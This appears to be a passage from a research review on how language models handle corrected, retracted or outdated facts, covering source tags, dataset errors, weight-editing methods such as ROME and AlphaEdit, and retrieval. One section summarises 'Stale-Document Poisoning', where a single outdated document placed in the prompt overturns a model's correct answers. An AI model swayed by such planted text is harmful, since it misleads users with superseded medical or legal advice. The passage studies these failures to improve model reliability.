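Pham and colleagues also looked for attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that resolve conflicts in general, but found no evidence of any. They suggest that separate circuits hold the competing facts. But nothing in their training text marked either biography as newer, so a component that selects current facts would have had no cue to use. Their interventions were also less effective on real entities. Replacing the signal at layer 44 of GPT-2 XL changed 9% of answers about real entities, compared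 with 21% of answers about invented people.

### Learning which sources are reliable

An earlier study by two of the researchers behind *Fresh in Memory* tested whether models learn more from sources that have proved useful (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*). "Meta-learning" here means learning that changes how a model learns later. It is implicit because the training method is not explicitly designed to produce it.

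They again replaced the names of famous people with random strings, this time for 4,000 people, and finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Short statements linked each string to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every statement began with a tag, also a random string, that stood for its source. The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on statements together with questions and answers about the same strings. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what "xyz" did was "queen". Statements with the unreliable tag never agreed with them.
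2. The model trained on statements about new strings, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so learning more from one source couldn't lower the loss.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings more accurately when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The training loss was almost the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of statement about equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged ones when answering. The researchers call the differences "small but significant" and show them in graphs, averaged over 20 runs, but give no figures for their size.

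The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string. But on this test the model did better with statements carrying a third tag, which it had not met in the first stage, than with those carrying the reliable tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. The researchers can't explain the result, and it didn't recur when they merged the two stages.

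They also varied how reliable the tags were. When half the statements with each tag were true, the model treated the tags alike. When 95% of the statements with the reliable tag were true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true statements with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted those false statements. An official publisher's good record could likewise help its errors persist in a model.

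### Why a tag could change what a model learns

The main proposed explanation relies on similarity between gradients, which also helped to predict which connected facts change together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how closely the gradient of each statement matched those of its k questions, averaged over n statements:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(\nabla\,\text{statement}_i,\ \nabla\,\text{question}_{i,j}\big)$$

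Before the model had trained on the new strings, alignment was already higher for statements with the reliable tag, so a training step on one of those statements would improve the related answers more.

Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches favours weights with well-aligned gradients. In line with this, the effect weakened as the batches grew and nearly disappeared when each step used all the data. But the models also did worse overall with large batches, so these results don't establish the cause. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. Developers also train the largest models on large batches, and the study can't show whether model size or batch size would have the stronger influence there.

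The model probably doesn't look up a statement's source when it answers. With the usual word order, probes could not recover which tag a string's statement had carried. A model could therefore learn less from a doubtful source but be unable to tell a user later that the claim came from one.

The position of the tag matters too. On the direct test, the effect appeared only when the person's name came after both the string and the tag. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a notice at the end of a document comes too late to affect how the model processes the claim.

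### Agreement with the majority

The new statements in that study did not contradict anything, whereas *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested conflicting sources. The researchers finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on texts about 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details, and five in another style gave a conflicting set. The researchers then checked which version the model assigned a higher probability in a short, plain sentence. A score of 50% means no preference.

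| Style of one version | Style of the other | Model preferred the first column (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7 |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3 |

These preferences are modest, and they would not help with the driver directive, because a directive and its corrigendum are equally formal.

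Li and colleagues suspected that models favour features that usually accompany agreement with the rest of the data. To test this, they began each conflicting text with a reference to the same invented newspaper. One version always came from a volume numbered below 1,000 and the other from one above 1,000. For some of the people, they added unsourced texts supporting one version or the other. For the rest, the model had only the two conflicting texts.

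When most of the added texts agreed with the low volumes, which in a real newspaper would be the older issues, the model came to prefer the low volumes for the remaining people too. It had almost no preference when the added texts were evenly split. The model could therefore use something like a date to choose between versions, but whether it preferred low or high volumes depended on which ones most of the added texts agreed with. Making the novels agree with nine out of ten added texts also reversed the model's preference for newspapers over novels.

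This is a problem for corrections, which start out in the minority. If copies of an error usually outnumber its correction, the same process could teach a model to discount texts that look like corrections. But it could help a model accept a real change in the world, since later articles usually reflect the change. Both possibilities are extrapolations from the experiment, which used only finetuning on invented biographies.

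Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of their synthetic documents had little effect on the model's belief, although replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened that belief somewhat. The documents all supported the same claim, so the training set contained no competing version from another source.

### Labelling the source during pretraining

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that developers ordinarily pretrain models on documents in no particular order and without information about their origin. Models therefore have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial style.

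Developers can add the missing information. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text, then left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens did as well on general tests as one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic did not noticeably affect the speed of training.

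A label can help a model even if nothing tells the model in advance what the label means. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training text was junk, which greatly reduced how much a model learned from the rest. Putting the same special token, with no explanation, in front of every useful document reversed much of this loss. Similarly, *Metadata Conditioning* tested scrambled web addresses and concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

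None of these studies tested contradictory documents. A source label can help when a careful publisher contradicts a careless one, but it can't show which of one publisher's versions is newer. The Official Journal, for example, published both the one-year rule and its correction.

### Dates, and what year the model takes it to be

Dates can put the versions of a fact in order, and models do connect facts with the periods when they were true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on pairs of statements that gave the same fact, one with a correct date and one with a wrong date. The five best models gave the correctly dated statement the higher probability in 72 to 83% of comparisons.

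Including a date in the question also helps a model give the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* studied cases in which a model favoured the older office-holder although it could be prompted to give the newer one. Starting the question with a date from the newer holder's term switched the preference in 61 to 81% of these cases, compared with 15 to 42% for an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact. The comparison is biased towards dates, because the researchers selected cases in which another dated question had already brought out the newer holder. In practice, people asking who holds an office now rarely include the year.

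A developer would also struggle to find the questions that need a date. A probe trained to recognise such conflicts from the model's internal state scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

A model can follow an instruction to give the current fact only if it has some idea of the current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models have two such ideas, which training and prompting can change separately. One appears in the verb tense a model predicts. After "In 1960 there", it predicts "was", but if the year is late enough, it predicts "is" or "will". The model's implied current year is the year at which present and future forms become more likely than past forms. In 13 models without instruction training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

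The other is the year a model states when asked. The two roughly agree after instruction training, but a prompt can make them differ. When the system prompt specified a different year, the stated year matched it in 94.6% of 351 attempts and the implied year in 1.7%. A model might therefore correctly repeat that it is 2026 and still choose its verbs as if it were 2023. The study doesn't show which of the two years, if either, guides the choice between an old fact and a new one.

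Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, instead built chronological order into the model. They trained separate small models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For a question with a date, the system leaves out every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced errors that relied on later knowledge by up to 15%. The method mainly protects answers about the past, because for a question about today the system leaves nothing out and models trained on old text still contribute.

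### Corrections that never reach the training data

A model can't learn from a notice that isn't in its training data. The Gracia measurements that include the driver directive cover European law, internet standards and retracted science.

Gracia searched EurlexResources, a legal training dataset that contains EU acts, for errors that the EU had corrected in a single language version of an act (French, Italian or English). The search could distinguish the erroneous wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset still had the erroneous wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%). Three files with 337,204 documents contained no corrigendum. In a random sample of 100 uncorrected errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20.

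Some of the errors also circulate on the open web. At least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors, including the French one-year rule, appeared uncorrected in FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's own. In a sample of a related collection, FineWeb, Gracia found the old wording for 60 of 2,321 verified errata to internet standards. The corrected text also appeared for only two of the 60. The count of 60 falls to two if each erratum is dated by its last update instead of by when someone reported it.

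The science dataset peS2o contained about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, the dataset contained no mention of the retraction. About 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, and about 22% cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review.

Gracia registered the methods and predictions before each step, and six quality controls failed:

| Step | Failed control | What Gracia did next |
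|---|---|---|
| Finding uncorrected EU passages | 24 of 30 cases right | Tightened the search rule, then got 30 of 30 on a new sample |
| Estimating how often errors circulate on the web | Failed twice | Reported a minimum count instead of a rate |
| Matching retracted papers | 25 of 30 right | Measured precision on 150 new cases and adjusted the total |
| Counting later citations within peS2o | 19 of 30 right | Used another database, OpenAlex |
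| Judging how later papers use retracted ones | 24 of 32 confirmed | Reported individual cases only |

The 95.5% figure therefore depends on a rule that Gracia changed after seeing results. Claude, an AI model, made nearly all the classifications and rechecked them in separate sessions, but these rechecks would not catch an error it made consistently. A law student reviewed the legal examples and a few of the model answers. Gracia also has a commercial interest. He has applied for patents and co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measuring instrument and sells companies knowledge tools in the same field.

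### What models answer about corrected texts

Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected texts of EU acts. Five models answered them without any documents: Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. More than half of the 295 answers gave neither version, and a model admitted not knowing only once. Of the 127 answers that gave one of the two versions, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. Because there were so few questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 60%.

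The error rate was 53% for corrections to a rule's scope and 32% for other corrections. On one question about plastics in contact with food, all five models answered that a test was optional. It was optional in the original text, but the correction made it compulsory.

An error rate of 45% is close to what guessing between the two versions would give, so it doesn't show that the models had learned the old texts. The test also had no questions about uncorrected passages to show how often these models get EU law wrong in general.

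Gracia also looked for a link between wrong answers and the training data by comparing a legal language model with the general model it was built from. The legal model's training data included EurlexResources, so Gracia expected it to prefer the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often than the general model. The legal model preferred that wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the errors in the datasets cause the errors in the answers.

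### Labels in the prompt and labels in training

In a further test, the same five models received the original and corrected passages side by side and had to choose which one applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. They picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

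The results changed when each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original text or the corrigendum. The four larger models chose the corrected passage 99 to 100% of the time, and Mistral 7B chose it 65% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically gives the answer, but it shows that the larger models can apply the rule that a corrigendum replaces the original.

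Other research on conflicting passages in a prompt fits this result. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families followed labels for recency more consistently than labels for reliability, and generally did better when the newer source came last. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when two passages conflict, models also prefer the one from the source with the better reputation.

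Gracia did not test labels in training data, and success in a prompt is weak evidence that they would work there. A model reading a prompt has both passages and both labels available when it chooses, whereas in training the two documents usually appear far apart, and the model has to answer later with neither label in its context. The earlier experiments with disclaimers in synthetic documents show that a model can easily understand a warning in a prompt and still learn the claim it warns about in training. The tag experiments are more encouraging, but the tags had a small effect that depended on their position.

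A researcher could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same original and corrected acts. The training text would have dates and correction labels before each passage for one model, after each passage for another, and none for a third. The researcher would then ask each model about the rules without showing any label. Varying how often the original acts appear in training would show whether labels lead a model to give the corrected rule even when the old version is more common.

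Dataset builders can deal with known errors before that result is available. EUR-Lex links acts to their corrected versions, and the organisations that track internet standards and retractions publish their records in machine-readable form. Gracia proposes using these records to drop, replace or flag outdated text. Of these three options, only flagging depends on the model learning what the label means.

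## Ways of delivering a revision with fewer side effects

Removing outdated text from a dataset helps the next model trained on it, but does not change a finished model that already gives the one-year rule. A developer can correct that model by training it further, editing its weights or using retrieval, in which a search program finds the corrected document and puts it in the prompt.

### Writing the consequences into the training text

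A model trained on a bare statement of the two-year rule may still tell the haulier to delete records after eighteen months. Varied examples can spell out such consequences, but somebody has to write them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, gave this job to the model itself, since a model can often reason about a statement in its prompt that it couldn't use after training. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. For an update, the method has four steps:

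1. The developer supplies the new fact, which the method treats as true.
2. The model writes statements that follow from it. In one version, the model first recalls related facts and combines them with the new one.
3. The model can check whether each statement really follows, and the software discards those that don't fit.
4. The model turns the rest into questions and answers, which the developer uses for finetuning.

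The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with invented changes from MQuAKE. The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions that each method got right.

| Method | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the facts alone | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT (weight editing) | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo (retrieval) | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Deductive Closure Training | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

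The model is now old and the scores are low, but the advantage over plain finetuning is large. Deductive Closure Training also helped with reversed facts. After plain finetuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. The method raised this to 48.3%, although accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

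The method's main weakness is that it relies on the model's own reasoning. If the model wrongly concludes that the four-month averaging period has doubled too, finetuning will teach that mistake along with the correction. The method can also run without a trusted fact, by keeping the consistent set of statements to which the model assigns the highest probability. That would be the wrong setting for a revision, because a model confident in the old version could reject the new one.

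In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) call a similar approach System-2 finetuning. They wrote 75 hypothetical news items about maths, coding, discoveries, records and world events, each with five questions about its consequences. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights did well on such questions when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after finetuning on the news alone.

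The researchers then had the models write three kinds of training text: paraphrases, implications, and questions with answers (called Self-QA). In Self-QA, a model wrote questions about a news item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt. The training examples left the item out. Self-QA worked best. In maths and coding, it helped the larger models do nearly as well as they did with the news in the prompt, but a gap remained in the other three subjects.

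But the models learned almost nothing when the researchers put the news item at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer. The researchers call this contextual shadowing and suggest that the news makes the answer too easy to predict. The gradient rule supports this explanation. If a model gives "deux" a probability of 0.02 without the corrigendum in view and 0.95 with it, including the corrigendum reduces the upward push on the score of "deux" from 0.98 to 0.05. A guide that states the two-year rule and then applies it to ten cases might therefore teach a model less than the ten cases would separately. Memory conditioned training should avoid this problem, because it puts old knowledge before the new text, so the new version stays hard to predict.

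As Self-QA made models better at answering from their weights, it sometimes made them worse at answering when the news was in the prompt, though longer training often reversed the decline.

None of these results shows how long such updates last. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence. They taught Qwen3 invented changes through background stories and multi-step questions, training it on five batches of changes one after another. Accuracy on earlier batches declined modestly, and a separate test found no loss on MMLU. Five batches is still few compared with years of revisions.

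### Replay and penalties on drift

Better examples help the new version spread, but they don't necessarily protect the model's other knowledge. Replay does, though it usually limits how much the model learns from the new material. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measured this trade-off in continued pretraining on new domains, including legal text and German. Increasing a fixed share of replay reduced forgetting but also reduced learning of the new domain. The paper's method gives more replay to the kinds of knowledge most vulnerable to forgetting. On legal text, with learning of the new domain held equal, this method raised the loss on old material by 0.071, compared with 0.125 under a fixed 10% share.

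Replay, which mixes earlier training text in with the new material, can reduce these side effects. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work in which replaying general pretraining text made learning the target material up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained tiny models of 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish. With replay, the models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate without the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

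Learning Spanish doesn't contradict English, though. When the update is a revision, the developer also has to keep the old version out of the replayed text, including any text that a model generates for replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original training data with text from the unmodified model. If that model had learned the French error, it could write "au moins un an" in the replayed text.

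Palit and colleagues finetuned a model without any replay and saw its recall of old facts rise slightly, then collapse. The early rise happened because finetuning made the model favour answers over other kinds of continuation. A small early improvement in old knowledge therefore isn't evidence that replay is working.

A drift penalty, such as the one in PopAnchor, needs no old documents. In the version that *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes, a setting called β multiplies the divergence between the model's predictions before and after the update. For a revision, the choice of prompts for this comparison matters a great deal. If the software uses the record-keeping question itself, and the update swaps the probabilities of "un" and "deux", from 0.90 and 0.02 to 0.02 and 0.90, the divergence is about 3.35, while the loss on "deux" falls by about 3.81. With β at 0.1,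 the penalty is 0.34, far less than the reduction in loss. With β at 2, the penalty is 6.7, and training would stop well short of the correction. PopAnchor avoids penalizing the intended change directly by calculating the penalty only on unrelated questions.

Elastic weight consolidation penalises movement in the weights instead. *Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, states it as

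$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where θ_i* is a weight's value before the update, λ sets the strength, and F_i estimates the weight's importance from the size of its gradients on old material. This suits additions better than contradictions. The weights that matter for the old version of a rule are probably among those that the new version needs to change. The GPT-2 runs that confined training to little-used neurons ran into the same conflict.

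Another option is to put the update in separate added weights. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, this isolates old knowledge well, but it can weaken transfer between old and new knowledge and slows answers slightly. For example, removing an unmerged LoRA restores the original model exactly.

### How a calculated edit works

ROME, the best-known editing method, treats one matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. An internal signal k, the key, represents the subject of the question. The product Wk, the value, carries information that leads to the answer. The method first finds a value, v_new, that would make the model output the new answer. It then looks for a matrix W′ that returns this value for the edited key k* and otherwise behaves as much like W as possible. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write the problem as

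$$\min_{W'}\ \mathbb{E}_k\,\lVert W'k - Wk\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k^* = v_{\text{new}}$$

and its solution as

$$W' = W + (v_{\text{new}} - Wk^*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and it makes the edit smaller in directions that are common among ordinary keys. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

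A small example shows how overlap between keys causes side effects. Suppose each key has only two numbers, C is the identity matrix, and the edited key is (1, 0). Any other key then receives a share of the change equal to its overlap with (1, 0). A key of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, and a key of (0, 1) gets none.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to block this leakage. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculate a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. Multiplying any edit Δ by P leaves the values of all those keys unchanged:

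$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The directions that P lets through form the null space of the protected knowledge. AlphaEdit then chooses the edit that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The three terms fit the new facts (keys K₁ and values V₁), keep the edit small, and protect the keys K_p of earlier edits.

In the two-number example, suppose AlphaEdit protects the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit can then respond only to the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), and must be 1.25 times as large to produce the full change for (1, 0). The protected key gets none of the change, but the key (0, 1), which the simple edit left alone, gets −75% of it. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves many more directions available for the edit, but the guarantee still covers only the protected keys. It is also approximate in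 practice, because almost every direction is used at least slightly and AlphaEdit treats nearly unused ones as free.

### Thousands of edits in succession

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, presents it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them on a large scale. Later researchers have used editing on a much larger scale. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on invented changes from CounterFact. The results for 2,000 edits come from Fang and colleagues, those for 5,000 and 10,000 from Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), and those for 20,877 from Liu and colleagues, who made the edits one at a time.

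| Edits | Method | New answer preferred (%) | Same, in a paraphrase (%) | Neighbouring facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | AlphaEdit | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |
| 20,877 | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 20,877 | Norm-Anchor Scaling | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

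These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model producing noise would get about 50% in every column, as AlphaEdit did after 5,000 edits. Its partial recovery at 10,000 edits is strange, and GPT-J's recovery, from 48.3% to 97.8% in the first column, is even stranger. Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the test.

A replication of AlphaEdit confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits, but the edited models generated incoherent text. The replication did not establish whether the edits or the published code caused this. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and the model had become worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the edited layer, which may disrupt AlphaEdit's calculation.

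Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to a feedback loop. With C left out, each edit changes the size of the matrix by

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k^*\rVert^2}$$

New values tend to be longer than the ones they replace, so the matrix grows. The larger matrix then leads to even longer values at the next edit, so growth becomes roughly exponential. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) recorded the norm of one GPT-J matrix growing from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits, an average increase of about 0.05% per edit.

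Norm-Anchor Scaling breaks the loop by shrinking each new value to the length that is typical in the unedited model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that several other long-lasting editors share a normalisation step and that removing it made performance collapse immediately.

Editing methods can now keep working through about twenty thousand changes, but they still affect other facts. Even with Norm-Anchor Scaling, scores on neighbouring facts ended 29 points below their starting level. Edited models also decline sooner on harder tests. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models followed instructions, and its own method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% at the twentieth edit to 59.2% by the fortieth.

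*WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested ways of updating five models of about 7 to 8 billion weights with real changes from Wikidata. Retrieval did far better than any editing method, though it took more computation per answer.

### Retrieval and the outdated document

A typical retrieval system cuts documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and puts them in the prompt. Adding the corrected directive takes minutes and cannot damage what the model knows about anything else. But the correction only helps if the search finds the right passage, and a question about Baillie Gifford's sponsorships might not bring up an article about a science festival that has dropped its sponsors.

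The collection may also still contain the old version. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then added one outdated document to the prompt. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed matching current documents 97 to 100% of the time.

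Across four open models of 7 to 72 billion weights, the rates ranged from 17% for software to 91% for medicine, and larger models were not consistently safer. An outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts behind the 17 to 91% range included an instruction to follow the document, so a model that gave the old answer was partly following instructions. The 30 and 37% figures are a better guide to ordinary retrieval. Each "document" was also a single line with a year and a recommendation, which gave the model little reason to doubt it.

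In another test with 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document fixed and changed only the supposed current date. Ideally, a model would follow the document if that date was before the reversal and ignore it if the date was after. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47, or in all 50 when a small table gave this information. Smaller models improved less. Like Gracia's test with labelled passages, this suggests that large models can use a clear statement of when a document is valid but don't reliably work this out from dates.

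An end date would suit an amendment, but a correction needs a statement that the old wording was never right.

### When the prompt withdraws a source

If a journal retracts one of five trials supporting a drug, the other four may still be enough to justify using it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open models of 4 to 32 billion weights take such remaining support into account within a conversation.

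In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority and the model chooses B. The next message withdraws the statement about priority and repeats the question. The model should now change its answer unless B also has the highest score.

Every model got the initial question right. After the withdrawal, average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay, because the models often dropped a conclusion when only one of its supports was withdrawn. When the models wrote out brief reasoning first, accuracy on answers that should stay rose to 74.5%. Models showed the same weakness on two sets of logic problems, but in a task about tracking where things are, models that answered directly did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay.

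Telling models to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Finetuning on such cases helped much more, but mostly on the kind of problem used for training. For many retractions, it is simpler for a retrieval system to delete the withdrawn document and start a fresh prompt with what is left, so the model never has to disregard something it has just used.

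### Keeping versions apart in the document store

Similarity search is bad at separating versions of a document because their texts are nearly identical. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.1 added a setting called "bias" to one of the library's components. A search for the setting's default value in version 2.0 ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because that page doesn't mention the setting and the later pages all discuss it.

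Some changes are not stated in any document. If a feature is missing from one version's manual and present in the next, finding out when it was added requires comparing the two manuals, because no single page states it.

VersionRAG records each passage's version and the order of the versions, and searches only the version that the question concerns. While building its index, it also compares neighbouring versions and stores a description of each change. The researchers tested it on 869 questions about software manuals and 547 about amended UK laws. On the software questions, it reached 94.4% accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini. Recording and filtering by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points over ordinary search. The stored changes added another 21 to 36 points on questions about changes that no document stated.

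A simple system can provide most of the benefit. A plain filter on version labels scored 85.5%, compared with 86.1% for the full structure without stored changes. Dates would be a poor substitute for these labels, because different versions can come out on the same day, as Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 did. Ahmed and colleagues still cut overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points by ranking newer documents higher. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

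A language model can also revise the store as new documents arrive. In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model compares each new document with related facts in the store, then confirms, keeps or rewrites each fact, or marks it as false. The store keeps a dated history of each fact, so marking one as false doesn't erase its earlier record. On real news and on invented conversations that stated every change directly, this method improved accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 points with Mixtral-8x7B and 6 to 10 with Llama 3 8B.

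It gave no clear gain when one change implied others. For example, if Bob moves to another company, Jane is no longer his colleague, though nobody states this. The same ripple problem occurs in the document store, but there a developer can read the entries and correct them.

### The routes compared

The table sets the routes side by side. "Untested" marks points on which the studies above offer no direct evidence for revisions.

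| Route | Persistence | Reach to consequences | Collateral damage | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with consequences written in | Lasts between conversations; modest loss over five batches, longer sequences untested | Good in maths and coding, weaker elsewhere | No MMLU loss in one study; distant facts largely untested | Exact if the update is a separate LoRA; otherwise uncertain |
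| Training with replay or a drift penalty | Untested | Untested | Lower, often at some cost to new learning; replay may restore the old version | Same as for the training it accompanies |
| Calculated weight edits | Up to about 20,000 edits with stabilisers; survival through later training untested | Weak to moderate, depending on the method | Substantial among neighbouring facts, even with AlphaEdit | Exact if the developer saved the change and made no later edits; otherwise untested |
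| Retrieval | Only while the store holds the document and the search finds it | Good if the search finds the right passage; weak for unstated changes in the store | None in the weights; outdated documents can overturn correct answers | Easy: remove or replace the document |

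## Analysis needed before and after an update

Whichever route a developer chooses, someone first has to write down which answers the revision should change. Otherwise, a tester can't tell intended changes to related answers from unintended errors. Writing this down is fairly easy for the driver directive, because the correction replaces one number, but it can be much harder. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, the most valuable player of the 1998 basketball season. It is unclear whether the edited model should conclude that Miller played for Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, or that the Bulls missed that year's finals.

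### Deciding what should change

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) raises twelve objections to the way researchers usually pose the problem. Several concern what the right answer is after an update. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the new fact doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Learning that an old claim is false often leaves similar uncertainty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, many other addresses are possible. A developer faces the same uncertainty when a retraction supplies no replacement.

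The right conclusion also depends on background assumptions, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple is slight evidence that all ravens are black. How strong the evidence is depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object, the question is settled. So two reasoners with different assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same observation without either making a mistake. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background assumptions before judging its answers.

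It is hard to grade answers about consequences that are only probable. If biologists report that a new species is a vertebrate, the estimated chance that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. Some benchmark questions are also too vague to have one answer. In CounterFact, the expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", although a web search lists 13 professions.

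A typical edit also comes without a source or evidence, so it is unclear whether a model should accept it. A developer wants a model to accept an official correction and to doubt a stranger who claims that the Space Needle is in London. Most tests replace true answers with false ones, whereas a correction does the opposite. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found it easier to insert a falsehood than to correct a mistake, so success with made-up revisions may overstate how well the same methods fix real errors.

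Measuring confidence is also difficult because a model can express it in two ways. It can assign "two years" a probability of 0.8, or write "two years, but I am only 80% sure" with a probability of 1. An update may change one without changing the other, so a test should record both.

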